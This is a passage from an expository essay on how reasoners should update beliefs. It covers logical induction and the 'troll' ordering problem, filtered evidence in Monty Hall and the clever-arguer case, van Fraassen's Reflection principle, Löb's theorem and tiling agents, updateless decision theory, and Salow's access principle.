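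Traders must also respond gradually to prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, they would profit at every possible price. But if a trader's orders have to change smoothly with the price, a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

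The algorithm in *Logical Induction* works by simulating all the traders itself.

1. It goes through a list of all efficient traders and admits one more each day.
2. For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, it makes a version that scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b.
3. It combines these versions into one giant trader. The kth trader on the list, with a budget of b, has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
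4. On day n, it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that such prices always exist. Roughly, the algorithm raises the price of anything the giant trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, until the giant trader makes no trades, except perhaps to buy at about $1 or sell at about $0, where it has almost nothing to gain.

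The giant trader's total gain over all days is less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + …, or $1. If one efficient trader made unlimited profits, its weighted profits would also be unlimited. The other traders' weighted losses total at most $2, so the giant trader would make unlimited profits too. Since it can't, no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Convergence in any order

Two theorems are directly relevant to the troll. One is the convergence theorem, which shows that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. The proof uses the coin bookmaker's strategy. If a price kept crossing some range forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying below the range and selling above it, without ever holding more than one share.

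The limit-coherence theorem shows that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of $1 for every sentence PA proves and $0 for every sentence it disproves. Another theorem in the paper shows that the limiting price of every undecided sentence is strictly between $0 and $1.

Neither theorem requires the process to reveal sentences in a helpful order. Both require that an algorithm generate the sequence and that PA be consistent. Limit coherence, but not convergence, also requires the process to eventually reveal enough to rule out every labelling that PA contradicts. Both results still hold if the troll chooses each theorem in response to the prices. Each day's prices depend only on what the process has revealed by then, so a computer can run the troll and the market in turn, producing one computable sequence of theorems. Under Eisenstat's prior, different orders lead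 to the same limit for an undecided sentence, but these theorems don't guarantee that for the market.

Logical induction also learns patterns that Eisenstat's prior can't. If an efficient algorithm generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who stated many results without proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe the next one before he could check it.

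Suppose again that every whole number has some property, but PA can prove this only one number at a time. After a million favourable cases, Eisenstat's reasoner could still give the next case a probability of 0.5. A logical inductor eventually learns to give the nth case a probability near 1 by day n, but its probability for the general law must stay below 1 even in the limit, because PA doesn't prove the law. No computable reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can become certain of every true generalisation as the cases accumulate.

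### Why the troll fails

The trolling proofs concern a reasoner that conditions one fixed prior on each new theorem, no matter how often the same trick has fooled it. A logical inductor doesn't have to set today's price for x equal to yesterday's conditional price. If the troll keeps pushing the price down and up, a trader can profit by buying low and selling high. The algorithm has to choose prices that stop that trader from profiting indefinitely, so the troll's implications eventually stop moving the price much.

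The inseparability of theorems and anti-theorems isn't an obstacle either. An algorithm can calculate the prices for any given day, but some of those prices are still wrong. The prices separate theorems from anti-theorems only in the limit, which no algorithm can calculate.

Conditioning does not by itself prevent convergence. Suppose an efficient algorithm can generate a list of sentences, and the whole list is consistent with PA. *Logical Induction* shows that if a logical inductor's prices on each day n are conditioned on the first n sentences, the resulting prices also form a logical inductor, for PA with the list added. The price of x would still converge even if the list consisted of the predictable troll's implications. The difference is that Demski's reasoner repeatedly conditions the same prior, whereas the prices here change every day before they are conditioned.

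Logical induction avoids Demski's result about honest speakers in a similar way. In that result, a listener who is 70% sure that a speaker will recite the theorems of PA must immediately give every theorem a probability of at least 0.7. A logical inductor can give the hypothesis about the speaker a high probability before it has raised the probability of each theorem to match, because it learns such relationships over time and satisfies them only approximately. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* compares the inductor's traders to Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses, because a trader can specialise in one kind of sentence and ignore the rest.

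### Monty Hall without the host

Demski also claims that a logical inductor could solve the Monty Hall problem without conditioning on the host's choice. Telling it that there is a goat behind door 3 would be enough. He argues that it would learn to respond correctly because traders could otherwise exploit it. He doesn't give a proof, but the theorems about logical inductors support a version of the claim for a long series of games.

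Suppose the contestant always picks door 1, and the host chooses evenly when he has a choice. Each game takes three days. On the first, the deductive process reveals nothing about the game. On the second, it reveals that there is a goat behind whichever door the host opened, 2 or 3, but reveals nothing about the host. On the third, it reveals where the car was. The basic theory doesn't allow for truly random events, so the car's position and the host's free choices depend on something fixed but hard to predict, such as distant digits of pi.

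If the inductor conditioned on the sentence it learns on the second day, it would charge the naive price of 50 cents for door 1. But in the games where it learns that day of a goat behind door 3, the car is behind door 1 only a third of the time. A trader who sold one share of door 1 in each of those games would gain about 17 cents a game on average, so the inductor has to learn to charge about 33 cents.

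The inductor predictably departs from conditioning on X. This doesn't expose it to Lewis's Dutch book, because when there is a goat behind door 3, the process doesn't always reveal it on the second day.

With the host who falls against a door at random, the inductor would learn to charge 50 cents after the same sentence. If each host ran half of the games in an unpredictable order, the price would settle at 40 cents. If the falling host ran only the even-numbered games, traders could use that pattern, and the inductor would learn a separate price for each host. It needs no hypothesis about hosts to learn any of these prices.

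This learning depends on three kinds of feedback:

- There must be many games in which the host behaves in the same way, or in a way that changes according to a pattern traders can find.
- Traders must be able to recognise the relevant games, either by working out what the process will reveal or by seeing the price of "there is a goat behind door 3" rise to nearly $1.
- An efficient algorithm must be able to work out where the car was in earlier games before the next price is due.

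Under these conditions, the average price matches the average outcome. For each price to approach 33 cents, there must also be no efficient method for picking out games in which door 1 wins unusually often or rarely.

The last kind of feedback matters because outcomes may be linked. *Logical Induction* describes statements that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of pi makes a whole block true or false. Before the digit is known, 50 cents is the right price for each statement. But after a billion true statements in a row, those prices look far too low, and after the next block they may look far too high. A trader can't learn much from results that arrive only after it has placed all its bets.

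The car buyer in the opening example gets no such feedback. Someone who buys one car from one seller hears one sales pitch, and the theorems about long series of games don't cover that case. They also don't help if the process never reveals which door hid the car. The price of door 1 must still converge, but not necessarily to the right value.

A defender of the orthodox rule can reply that the inductor implicitly conditions on the observation. The trader makes money by selling in the games where the process reveals the goat on the second day. By the third day, the process has also revealed a goat behind door 3 in many other games, including ones where the host opened door 2. The trader's profit therefore depends on when the inductor learned of the goat, which is the information that claims-X contains and X leaves out.

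Demski anticipated this reply and thought it stretched the meaning of the rule, because a logical inductor receives only X, with no information about its source. The example supports the defender's reply more than Demski allows, because the prices would be wrong if no trader could use the timing. But the inductor doesn't need a prior probability for everything the host might do, which is what made the orthodox rule so hard to apply. It relies instead on a long record of games, which an agent facing a new speaker doesn't have.

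### Guarantees without a deadline

All these guarantees concern the long run. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. A market could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, or get the first million Monty Hall games wrong, and still be a logical inductor.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to settle near $1. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. It could then be used to decide whether PA proves a sentence x by running two searches at once, one for a proof of x and one for a margin that the price of x falls outside after the day computed for that margin. The first search succeeds if x is a theorem. Otherwise the limiting price is below $1, so the second succeeds.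 No algorithm can decide which sentences PA proves, so no algorithm can compute these days.

The criterion therefore puts no limit on the harm a bad order can do in the meantime. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* does somewhat better because its accounting limits how often a troll can swing a price. The giant trader gains less than $1 in total, and the weighted losses of its other members come to at most $2, so the weighted gain of any one member is less than $3. If the trader who profits from swings is tenth on the list and has a budget of $1, its weight is 1/2¹¹, so it can never gain more than $3 × 2¹¹, or $6,144. One permitted version of its strategy earns at least 40 cents each time the price goes from below 10 cents to above 90 cents and back. The troll can therefore cause at most about 15,000 such swings after that trader joins the market.

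If the trader were hundredth on the list, the limit on the number of swings would be above 10³¹. The limit doesn't restrict when the swings happen, so the troll can leave a price near zero for any length of time before pushing it up again. Knowing that the price will eventually settle doesn't protect an agent that has to act before then.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying one list of possible prices after another and checking each against every relevant combination of true and false sentences. *Logical Induction* calls the result "ultimately impractical". Stricter limits on the traders would make the algorithm faster, but it would then learn fewer patterns.

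The algorithm also assigns prices to more and more sentences without concentrating on those that matter for a decision. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) discusses it alongside the boundedly rational inductive agent, a related design that makes decisions by giving each one to the trader who bids the most for it. The paper treats the main result for each design as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can consistently beat the market. In both designs, a hypothesis gains influence by making money, so it doesn't have to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe.

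## Trusting the beliefs one will have later

If beliefs may change without conditioning, an agent needs another way to tell a good change from a bad one. One proposal is to ask whether the agent would now defer to the beliefs it will have after the change. Answering this requires assigning probabilities to statements about the agent's own probabilities, which can lead to a paradox.

### A sentence about its own probability

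Gödel's coding makes it possible to write a sentence G that is true exactly when a given reasoner assigns G a probability below 1/2. A reasoner that always knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign any probability to G. If it gives G a probability below 1/2, such as 0.3, it is certain that G is true and should give G a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more, it is certain that G is false and should give G a probability of 0.

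*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a much weaker kind of self-knowledge also leads to a contradiction. The reasoner only has to assume that whenever it is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain of it. Let λ be a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner is not certain of λ.

1. If the reasoner were certain of λ, it would be certain that it was certain of λ, and so certain that λ is false. It can't be certain of both λ and not-λ, so it isn't certain of λ.
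2. Step 1 is a proof of λ.
3. The reasoner is certain of everything its axioms prove, so it is certain of λ, which contradicts step 1.

The third step works only if the assumption about self-knowledge is one of the reasoner's axioms. The proof doesn't rule out a reasoner that happens to know its own certainties without assuming that it does.

Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936 concerns the same problem for truth. No consistent language that can express arithmetic contains a predicate that applies to exactly its own true sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, found by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They replaced truth with probability and allowed the reasoner's self-knowledge an arbitrarily small error. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

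if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, this forces the reasoner to give G a probability of exactly 1/2. A lower probability would make it certain of G, and a higher one would make it certain of not-G. At exactly 1/2, the reasoner is certain that its probability for G is between 0.4999 and 0.5001, or in any narrower range around 1/2, but it doesn't know whether that probability is below 1/2. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Someone following the principle could reply that their probability for the statement is almost exactly 30%, with about a 30% chance that it is very slightly lower.

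The proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that logical induction can always find prices. For each assignment of probabilities, it considers all the assignments that give probability 1 to correct statements of the first one's values, to within any margin of error. The theorem guarantees that at least one assignment does this for its own values. But it doesn't provide a way to calculate those values, and no algorithm could, because the construction gives probability 1 to every theorem of the underlying theory and probability 0 to every sentence the theory disproves. The reasoner also can't be certain that it obeys the principle for every sentence, since that would bring back the contradiction.

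The principle may also be too weak to guide decisions. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement, a reader imagined an agent choosing between a sure payoff of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence is true exactly when its probability is below 0.1, so its probability must be 0.1, and the gamble is worth 9 on average. The reader argued that an agent could obey the principle and still take the 5. If the agent assigns zero probability to gambling, the principle doesn't restrict its beliefs about what would happen if it gambled. It may believe that it would probably lose, and this belief keeps it from ever gambling.

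### Trust that rests on proof

A more direct way for an agent to trust a later version of itself would be to prove that everything the later version proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this if both versions reason in PA, since PA proves "if x is provable then x" only when it already proves x. An agent could prove a later version trustworthy only if that version used a weaker system. Yudkowsky's announcement describes each new version as losing mathematical strength.

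*Working through a small tiling result* gives a small example. A program is good if it takes a chocolate and accepts only good successors. One program takes the chocolate and accepts every successor it can prove to be good. A second program refuses the chocolate, so it is not good. Suppose the first program's theory proves that the first program is good. The theory then proves that if "the refuser is good" is provable, the first program would accept the refuser, and the refuser must be good because a good program accepts only good successors. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that the refuser is good, which is false. A sound theory therefore can't prove that the first program is good. The post attributes the difficulty to requiring a single proof of fixed length to show that later proofs of any length can be trusted.

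Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent may therefore avoid the obstacle posed by the theorem if it gives its later conclusions a high probability without proving them correct.

### Deferring to a belief one cannot predict

When Demski turned against his own prior in June 2016, he separated two ideas he had previously treated as one. An agent *Bayes-endorses* an update if the beliefs it would have after seeing some evidence equal its present probabilities conditional on that evidence. It *plan-endorses* the update if the plans that will look best given its later beliefs also look best to it now, when it supposes that it will hold those beliefs.

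He also stated a stronger condition that guarantees plan-endorsement. Let f be a complete set of later probabilities. For every sentence φ,

P(φ | later beliefs are f, and f(φ) = p) = p

An agent that meets this condition would adopt its later self's probabilities if it knew them. It would then evaluate every plan with those probabilities and reach the same conclusion as its later self.

Suppose an agent gives H a probability of 0.8 conditional on seeing a certain proof. It knows that after seeing the proof it will do a long calculation and assign H either 0.6 or 1, and it considers these equally likely. If it trusts the calculation, it now gives H a probability of 0.6 on the supposition that the calculation will yield 0.6, and likewise for 1. So it defers to its later self, even though its conditional probability of 0.8 is the average of the two possible answers and equals neither of them.

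Demski concluded that the strong condition implies Bayes-endorsement whenever the agent knows exactly how it will react to the evidence. If the agent already knew that the proof would lead it to 0.6, and it trusted that result, its conditional probability would also have to be 0.6.

Demski's conclusion also requires the later self to remember what it saw. An agent that will ignore all evidence can predict its later beliefs perfectly, and it defers to them because they are the beliefs it has now. But those later beliefs don't equal its current probabilities conditional on the evidence. If the later self is certain of the evidence it received, the present agent can infer that evidence from the later beliefs, and the conclusion follows.

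The distinction undercuts his earlier case for conditioning on provability, which assumed that plan-endorsement requires Bayes-endorsement. An agent that is still looking for proofs usually can't predict what its own calculations will show, so it can approve its later plans without making Bayesian updates on proofs. It also avoids being an easy target for the troll. Demski suggested that an agent might start with a very simple prior that mainly deferred to a good method of learning from proofs, but he did not explain how such a prior would come to trust a good method over a bad one.

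Demski found another fault in his earlier argument. He had wanted the agent to prepare for the case where its later self has a proof of x, but his prior conditioned on □x, the statement that a proof exists. The logic GLS doesn't connect the two. It treats "the theorem prover has printed a proof of x" as a sentence letter with no internal structure, so the prior allows a world in which the prover prints a proof of x but □x is false. To make plans that depend on □x, the agent would need a special channel from its own prover to its beliefs, and its trust in that prover wouldn't automatically extend to other provers in the world. The update was therefore not naturalistic after all. Demski didn't consider this fatal, but he noted that if an agent needs such a channel anyway, the channel might be enough without GLS.

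### Reflection and self-doubt

Philosophers had been discussing a similar condition since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection*. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it as follows, in slightly different notation:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

It follows that an agent's present probability for A should equal the average of the probabilities it might have later. *Radical Probabilism* (2017), a book chapter on Jeffrey's approach, uses this principle and Brian Skyrms's generalisation of it, the *martingale principle*, to judge whether an agent is learning consistently. Both apply even if no statement expresses what the agent learned.

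A series of probabilities is a martingale if, whatever has happened so far, the average of the possible next values equals the present value. If a belief is a martingale and stands at 0.1, it has at most a 1/9 chance of ever reaching 0.9, because otherwise its average later value would be above 0.1. But this is the chance according to the agent itself, and trusting its later beliefs doesn't make them accurate. The reasoner in Demski's trolling theorem also expected no change on average, and the troll could still push its beliefs up and down forever.

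Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book much like Lewis's. If an agent gives A a probability of 0.6 on the supposition that it will later give A a probability of 0.9, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on A from the agent at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one.

Sometimes, though, an agent clearly shouldn't defer to their later beliefs. Briggs recounts David Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it should not already be 99% sure. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows that they will forget the meal and later give it a probability of only 0.1, the rate at which they usually eat spaghetti. They should still trust their senses now. Van Fraassen's critics mostly used examples like that of Ulysses, who foresaw what the sirens would do to his mind. Van Fraassen (1995) replied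 with an argument that didn't rely on Dutch books.

Briggs keeps Reflection as a requirement only for agents who are certain that their later selves will condition on the evidence and that the evidence will be true. The possible pieces of evidence must also be such that exactly one of them will be the agent's total evidence. If the later self arrives at r, it must then have seen something that already has a conditional probability of r for the present self. Averaging over everything it might have seen gives r again. An agent with doubts about its later self should instead use

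P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D_r

where D_r is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the probability its evidence will support. This follows from the laws of probability alone, so it adds no new requirement, but it can make the calculation easier. In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician named Persi is so persuasive that a listener will believe whatever he reports about a fair coin toss. The listener is now 90% sure that Persi will know the result. If Persi reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. D₁ is therefore 0.05, and on the supposition that the listener will become certain of heads, heads has a probability of 0.95.

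Briggs argues that van Fraassen's Dutch book shows self-doubt, not incoherence. The person about to take the drug expects to reason badly later and can lose money to the bookmaker, but their current beliefs don't contradict each other.

Briggs also reports Jonathan Weisberg's criticism of van Fraassen's claim that conditioning leads to Reflection. Weisberg found that the argument confuses the opinions an agent might actually reach with those it thinks it might reach. An agent could condition perfectly while suspecting that it won't, and it would then have reason not to defer to its later self. Conversely, Demski's agent can defer to its later self without expecting that self to make Bayesian updates.

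### Self-trust in a logical inductor

Exact deference also fails for sentences like G. Let φ be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's later self gives φ a probability below 1/2. The present agent should be certain of φ if it supposes that its later self will give φ a probability of 0.3, and certain of not-φ if it supposes that the probability will be 0.7. So neither Reflection nor Demski's strong condition can hold for every sentence.

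*Logical Induction* proves approximate versions instead. Suppose the nth sentence in a series is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. The prices on those days approach 80 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can find a bias. For any efficiently generated list of sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n also approaches the price the inductor expects it to have on some chosen later day, f(n). If the inductor expected a higher price later, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then.

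The self-trust theorem goes further. Take an efficiently generated list of sentences φₙ, a probability pₙ for each that can be computed efficiently from the prices so far, and an efficiently generated list of positive widths δₙ. Let the weight wₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is pₙ or less, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, with a steady rise in between. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

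Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ), apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows

Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φₙ, conditional on it later giving φₙ a probability above pₙ, is at least pₙ. For example, conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 95%, it gives that statement a probability of at least about 95% now, even if its current unconditional probability is low. This reading requires dividing by Eₙ(wₙ), so it is informative only if the probability the inductor gives to having the later belief doesn't also shrink to zero.

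The gradual weight is needed because of paradoxical sentences. Suppose φₙ is true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. If the inductor supposes that the price will be 50 cents or more, then φₙ is certainly false, and the inductor is right not to defer to that price. But if it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φₙ a probability of roughly 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise when its later self faces a paradox.

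Like other results about logical induction, the theorem holds only in the long run, and it covers only the inductor's own later prices. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes Demski's more recent work on when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other progress by AI.

### A later self that ignores the filter

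Suppose a Monty Hall contestant knows that after the host opens a door, she will consider only that there is a goat behind it. She now gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 and will later give it 1/2, whichever door he opens. If she deferred to her later self, she would have to adopt 1/2 before the host did anything. She should stay at 1/3, so Briggs's correction is 1/6.

In the clever arguer example, a buyer assigns a probability of 0.5 to the box holding a diamond. He knows that the arguer will report every favourable sign out of ten, and that he will later count only the reported signs. If he learns in advance that he will end up 84% sure, he can infer that the arguer will report exactly four signs. He should therefore lower his probability to 0.31, even though he has learned that he will become more confident. If he learns that he will end up 96% sure, he can infer that the arguer will report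 eight signs, and the right probability is 0.92. On average, he will later be too confident by 0.36.

Briggs's conditions correctly exempt both people from Reflection. If their evidence is claims-X, their later selves don't condition on it. If their evidence is X, their later selves condition on something true, but the possible pieces of evidence overlap (there can be goats behind both door 2 and door 3), so the proof of Reflection doesn't apply.

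Asking whether to defer to one's later beliefs therefore exposes the mistake, but only because the present agent knows about the filter. If the buyer thought that the arguer picked four signs at random and would report whether each was present, he would expect his later self to be right at 0.84. He would then defer. The test compares later beliefs with present ones, so it can't reveal an error that both selves share.

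Deference is more useful when the later self will understand the filter better. Suppose the buyer will spend a day watching the arguer sell other boxes and will see each one opened. He can trust the estimate he will have by evening without working out now what every possible arguer would do, which is the hardest part of the orthodox rule. But he needs some reason to think he will learn the right lesson from the day's sales.

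### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, makes the earlier self's view decisive. Demski and colleagues describe two versions, both due to Wei Dai. In UDT 1.0, an agent that observes o takes the action a with the highest expected utility, calculated from its original prior p on the supposition that its policy responds to o with a:

choose a to maximise E_p(utility | my response to o is a)

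UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, covering every possible observation. This matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, and is then told that it is choosing for the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. Under UDT 1.0, the agent will press red if it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion. Under UDT 1.1, it compares complete policies and chooses green both times.

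Demski and colleagues define trusting a later self as not wanting to modify it, given the chance. They assume that an agent's payoff depends only on its behavior, not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that behaves identically without it, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one enormous calculation, which leaves no later reasoning to trust. They want trust to be possible even when the earlier self can't predict what the later one will do, as in Demski's strong condition.

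UDT 1.0 leaves the later self more to work out. But their first proof for it assumes that the agent has no problems coordinating with itself. They concede that this amounts to assuming, without justification, that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then replace this with narrower assumptions, including one about how well the agent expects its later choices to turn out. *Tiling Without Omniscience* examines what happens if that assumption holds only approximately. Any error carries over in full to the conclusion, so the agent may still expect some gain from modifying itself unless learning shrinks the error to zero.

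An updateless agent can completely trust its later beliefs without deferring to its later self about what to do. Plan-endorsement judges a plan assuming that certain later beliefs arise, while UDT also counts what the plan earns if they don't. In the counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, the earlier self can fully accept a later proof that the digit is zero and agree that paying then loses $100. It still wants its later self to pay, because of what this policy would earn if the digit were one.

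An updateless agent making an ordinary bet on the digit will rely on its own calculation only if it considers the calculation likely to be right under its prior. It therefore needs some trust in its later reasoning to benefit from it.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* says UDT's main attraction is that the agent already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it doesn't need to bind or rewrite itself. The post also asks what such an agent should do if Omega keeps coming back to demand another $10 over the same coin toss. *Coherent Care* argues against theories that simply act on updated beliefs, but it doesn't claim that UDT is perfect.

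An updateless buyer facing the clever arguer depends on his prior in the same way. He can decide in advance to pay less for a box with four reported signs than for one with eight, and he will keep to this policy however persuasive the arguer is. But he sets those prices using his original beliefs about how the arguer selects signs. If those beliefs are wrong, watching the arguer will help him only if his policy already allows for learning from it.

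## Whether the way a fact was learned is part of the evidence

The buyer does better if he takes account of how the arguer picks signs, whatever theory he follows. On the orthodox view, this information is part of his evidence, because an agent should condition on its whole observation, including how it learned the fact. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* calls ignoring how a fact was learned a standard error in Bayesian updating. Critics agree that the source matters but doubt that an agent always has such an observation to condition on.

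### From X to "I observed X"

Let observes-X be the event that the agent observes X. It can differ from X just as claims-X does.

In Demski's dialogue between an orthodox Bayesian and a sceptic, the sceptic asks why the agent should stop at observes-X. If the agent ought to use the fact that it observed X, then it also ought to use the fact that it observed that it observed X, and so on without end. The Bayesian answers that observing something implies observing that one observes it, which would make the regress harmless. An agent observes only truths, so "I observed that I observed X" implies "I observed X". If the converse also holds, as the Bayesian claims, the two statements are true in exactly the same situations. The same is then true of every later step, so conditioning on any of them gives the same probabilities.

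The sceptic's counterexample is a subliminal impression, from which a person learns X without learning that she observed it. Suppose a screen replaces the speaker who reported on a hidden die. It flashes "1, 2, 3 or 4" too briefly for a viewer to notice, but leaves her sure that the die didn't land on 5 or 6. If she allowed for how the messages are chosen, her probability of a 3 would fall from 1/4 to 1/6. But she doesn't know she saw a message, so she has no reason to make this correction. Demski considers the Bayesian's principle faulty. He thinks an agent can't always condition on observes-X, even though it would do better if it could.

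Ordinary eyesight may cause the same trouble. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, discusses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A viewer can reliably judge the hand's position only to within one minute. If it is at 53, she learns that it is between 52 and 54, and if it is at 52, that it is between 51 and 53. Each position gives her different evidence, so if she could observe that her evidence was "between 52 and 54", she could infer that the hand was at exactly 53, which is more precise than her eyesight allows.

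### Arranging to hear good news

Salow defends the Bayesian's answer by arguing for a stronger claim, the *access principle*. It holds that if p is part of an agent's evidence, the evidence implies that p is part of it, and if p is not part of the evidence, the evidence implies that p is not. Salow argues that if the principle failed for an agent, that agent could steer itself towards a belief it wanted.

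Derek Parfit thought that people could steer themselves toward a belief by choosing what to read. Someone trying to believe in God, for example, might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that such readers know how they chose the books. A reader who picks up a creationist book already expects it to contain some facts that count against evolution. If those facts are weaker evidence than expected, the book should make the reader more confident of evolution. Salow counts an inquiry as biased only if the expected support for a belief afterwards differs from its support now. Selective reading doesn't create this difference for someone who takes the selection into account.

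It becomes possible if access fails. Some philosophers hold that a person who looks at a red wall in good light has "the wall is red" as evidence, while a person who looks at a white wall under a red lamp has only "the wall looks red" and can't tell that anything is missing. Suppose an employee wants to believe that her colleagues like her, and a friend knows whether they do. She could ask the friend for one of three arrangements:

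- The friend paints a white wall red if her colleagues like her, and otherwise shines a red lamp on it.
- The friend sets the unmarked clock to 53 if they like her, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54.
- The friend presents a red wall and a real bird call if they like her. Otherwise, the friend tosses a coin and replaces one of the two with an illusion, either a white wall under a red lamp or a bird flute.

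If she starts at 0.5 and conditions on whatever her evidence is supposed to be, she ends up as follows.

| Arrangement | If they like her | If they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Clock | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Wall and bird call | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With the clock at 52, for instance, she can rule out 54 but not 53. That removes half the cases in which her colleagues dislike her and none in which they like her. In the third arrangement, her probability that they like her rises whether or not they do, and she knows beforehand that it will. Salow finds it obvious that nobody could reassure themselves in this way, and concludes that the accounts of evidence behind these examples are wrong.

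The employee conditions only on truths, but the truths she might learn overlap, as in Monty Hall. If she could condition on which evidence she had, each arrangement would reveal what her colleagues think, and the average would return to 0.5. If her evidence is only how the wall looks and how the bird sounds, she learns nothing and stays at 0.5. For the clock, Salow follows Robert Stalnaker in suggesting that her evidence depends on her best guess about the hand's position. When the hand is at 52, she may guess 51, which lets her rule out 53 and learn the bad news.

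Salow also argues that, under certain idealisations, an inquiry can be biased only if access fails, and that any failure of access would let someone construct a biased inquiry. One of the idealisations is logical omniscience, and Salow leaves open whether a person could bias an inquiry carried out purely by thinking. The result therefore doesn't directly cover a reasoner deciding which theorems to look for next.

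Salow admits that the access principle is a radical conclusion and that some readers will prefer to accept biased inquiry. Salow thinks the best reason to reject the principle is an argument from Brian Weatherson, which starts from the premises that rational people can be wrong about any ordinary subject and that only truths can be evidence. A rational person may therefore believe that a wall is red when it isn't, and fail to realise that its redness is not part of her evidence. If the access principle held, her evidence would imply that the wall's redness was not part of it, so her failure to realise this would be irrational.

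The employee's schemes are a good argument against conditioning on X when the agent can't tell what it has observed, but they don't show that agents can always tell. Someone who accepts Williamson's description of the clock could therefore keep it and look for another way to update in such cases. Salow objects that any rule blocking the third scheme would sometimes forbid a person from becoming more confident even when she was certain her evidence had become more favourable.

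### Where the observation ends

Jeffrey objected that there may be no certain observation at all. In another dialogue, Demski imagines him questioning an orthodox Bayesian who has become 80% sure, in dim light, that a cloth is red. The Bayesian first claims to be certain of having looked at a cloth, then, when pressed, of the light that reached the retina, and then of the activity of individual cells in the eye. Jeffrey answers that the retina sharpens contrast before it sends anything to the brain, that the optic nerve is noisy, and that most of the visual system receives only a processed version of the signal. Even if something were certain at one stage, the next might receive it with only 99% or 90% reliability. He sees no clean line between incoming signals and beliefs.

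In Jeffrey's example, someone looks at a cloth by candlelight and goes from 30% to 70% sure that it is green. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, quotes Jeffrey's view that we can't describe the exact quality of such an experience, only its effects on the observer. If so, the observer has no sentence about the experience to condition on.

One of Demski's readers replied that any updating procedure must have some input. The agent can be certain that the procedure received a particular message, and uncertain about everything that led to it. Suppose a camera reports whether a cloth is red and is right 90% of the time, and the wire from the camera then reverses the report 5% of the time. The message "red" arrives with probability 0.86 if the cloth is red and 0.14 if it isn't. An agent that starts at even odds should become 86% sure that the cloth is red, whereas one that ignored the wire's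 errors would become 90% sure. Any noise after the message arrives is a fault in the updating procedure itself, so the agent is no longer a Bayesian updater.

Demski answered that the prior must then model the whole channel, including the camera, the wire and anything else that can go wrong. The usual guarantees that a Bayesian will learn well also require its hypotheses to include the true process, which is difficult for an agent smaller than the world it models. The reader thought that one more noisy link made only a difference of degree, but accepted the point about hypotheses. Demski liked Jeffrey's idea of removing the boundary but had not seen Jeffrey show how to build a reasoner without one.

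It is harder to say what counts as evidence when an agent changes its mind by calculating. When a logical inductor searches for its next prices, more than one set may qualify, and Demski pointed out that there is generally no earlier message whose likelihood the inductor could have looked up. One could describe the change as conditioning on "the prices moved to these values", but those values are already the result of the update.

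### Yablo's three coins

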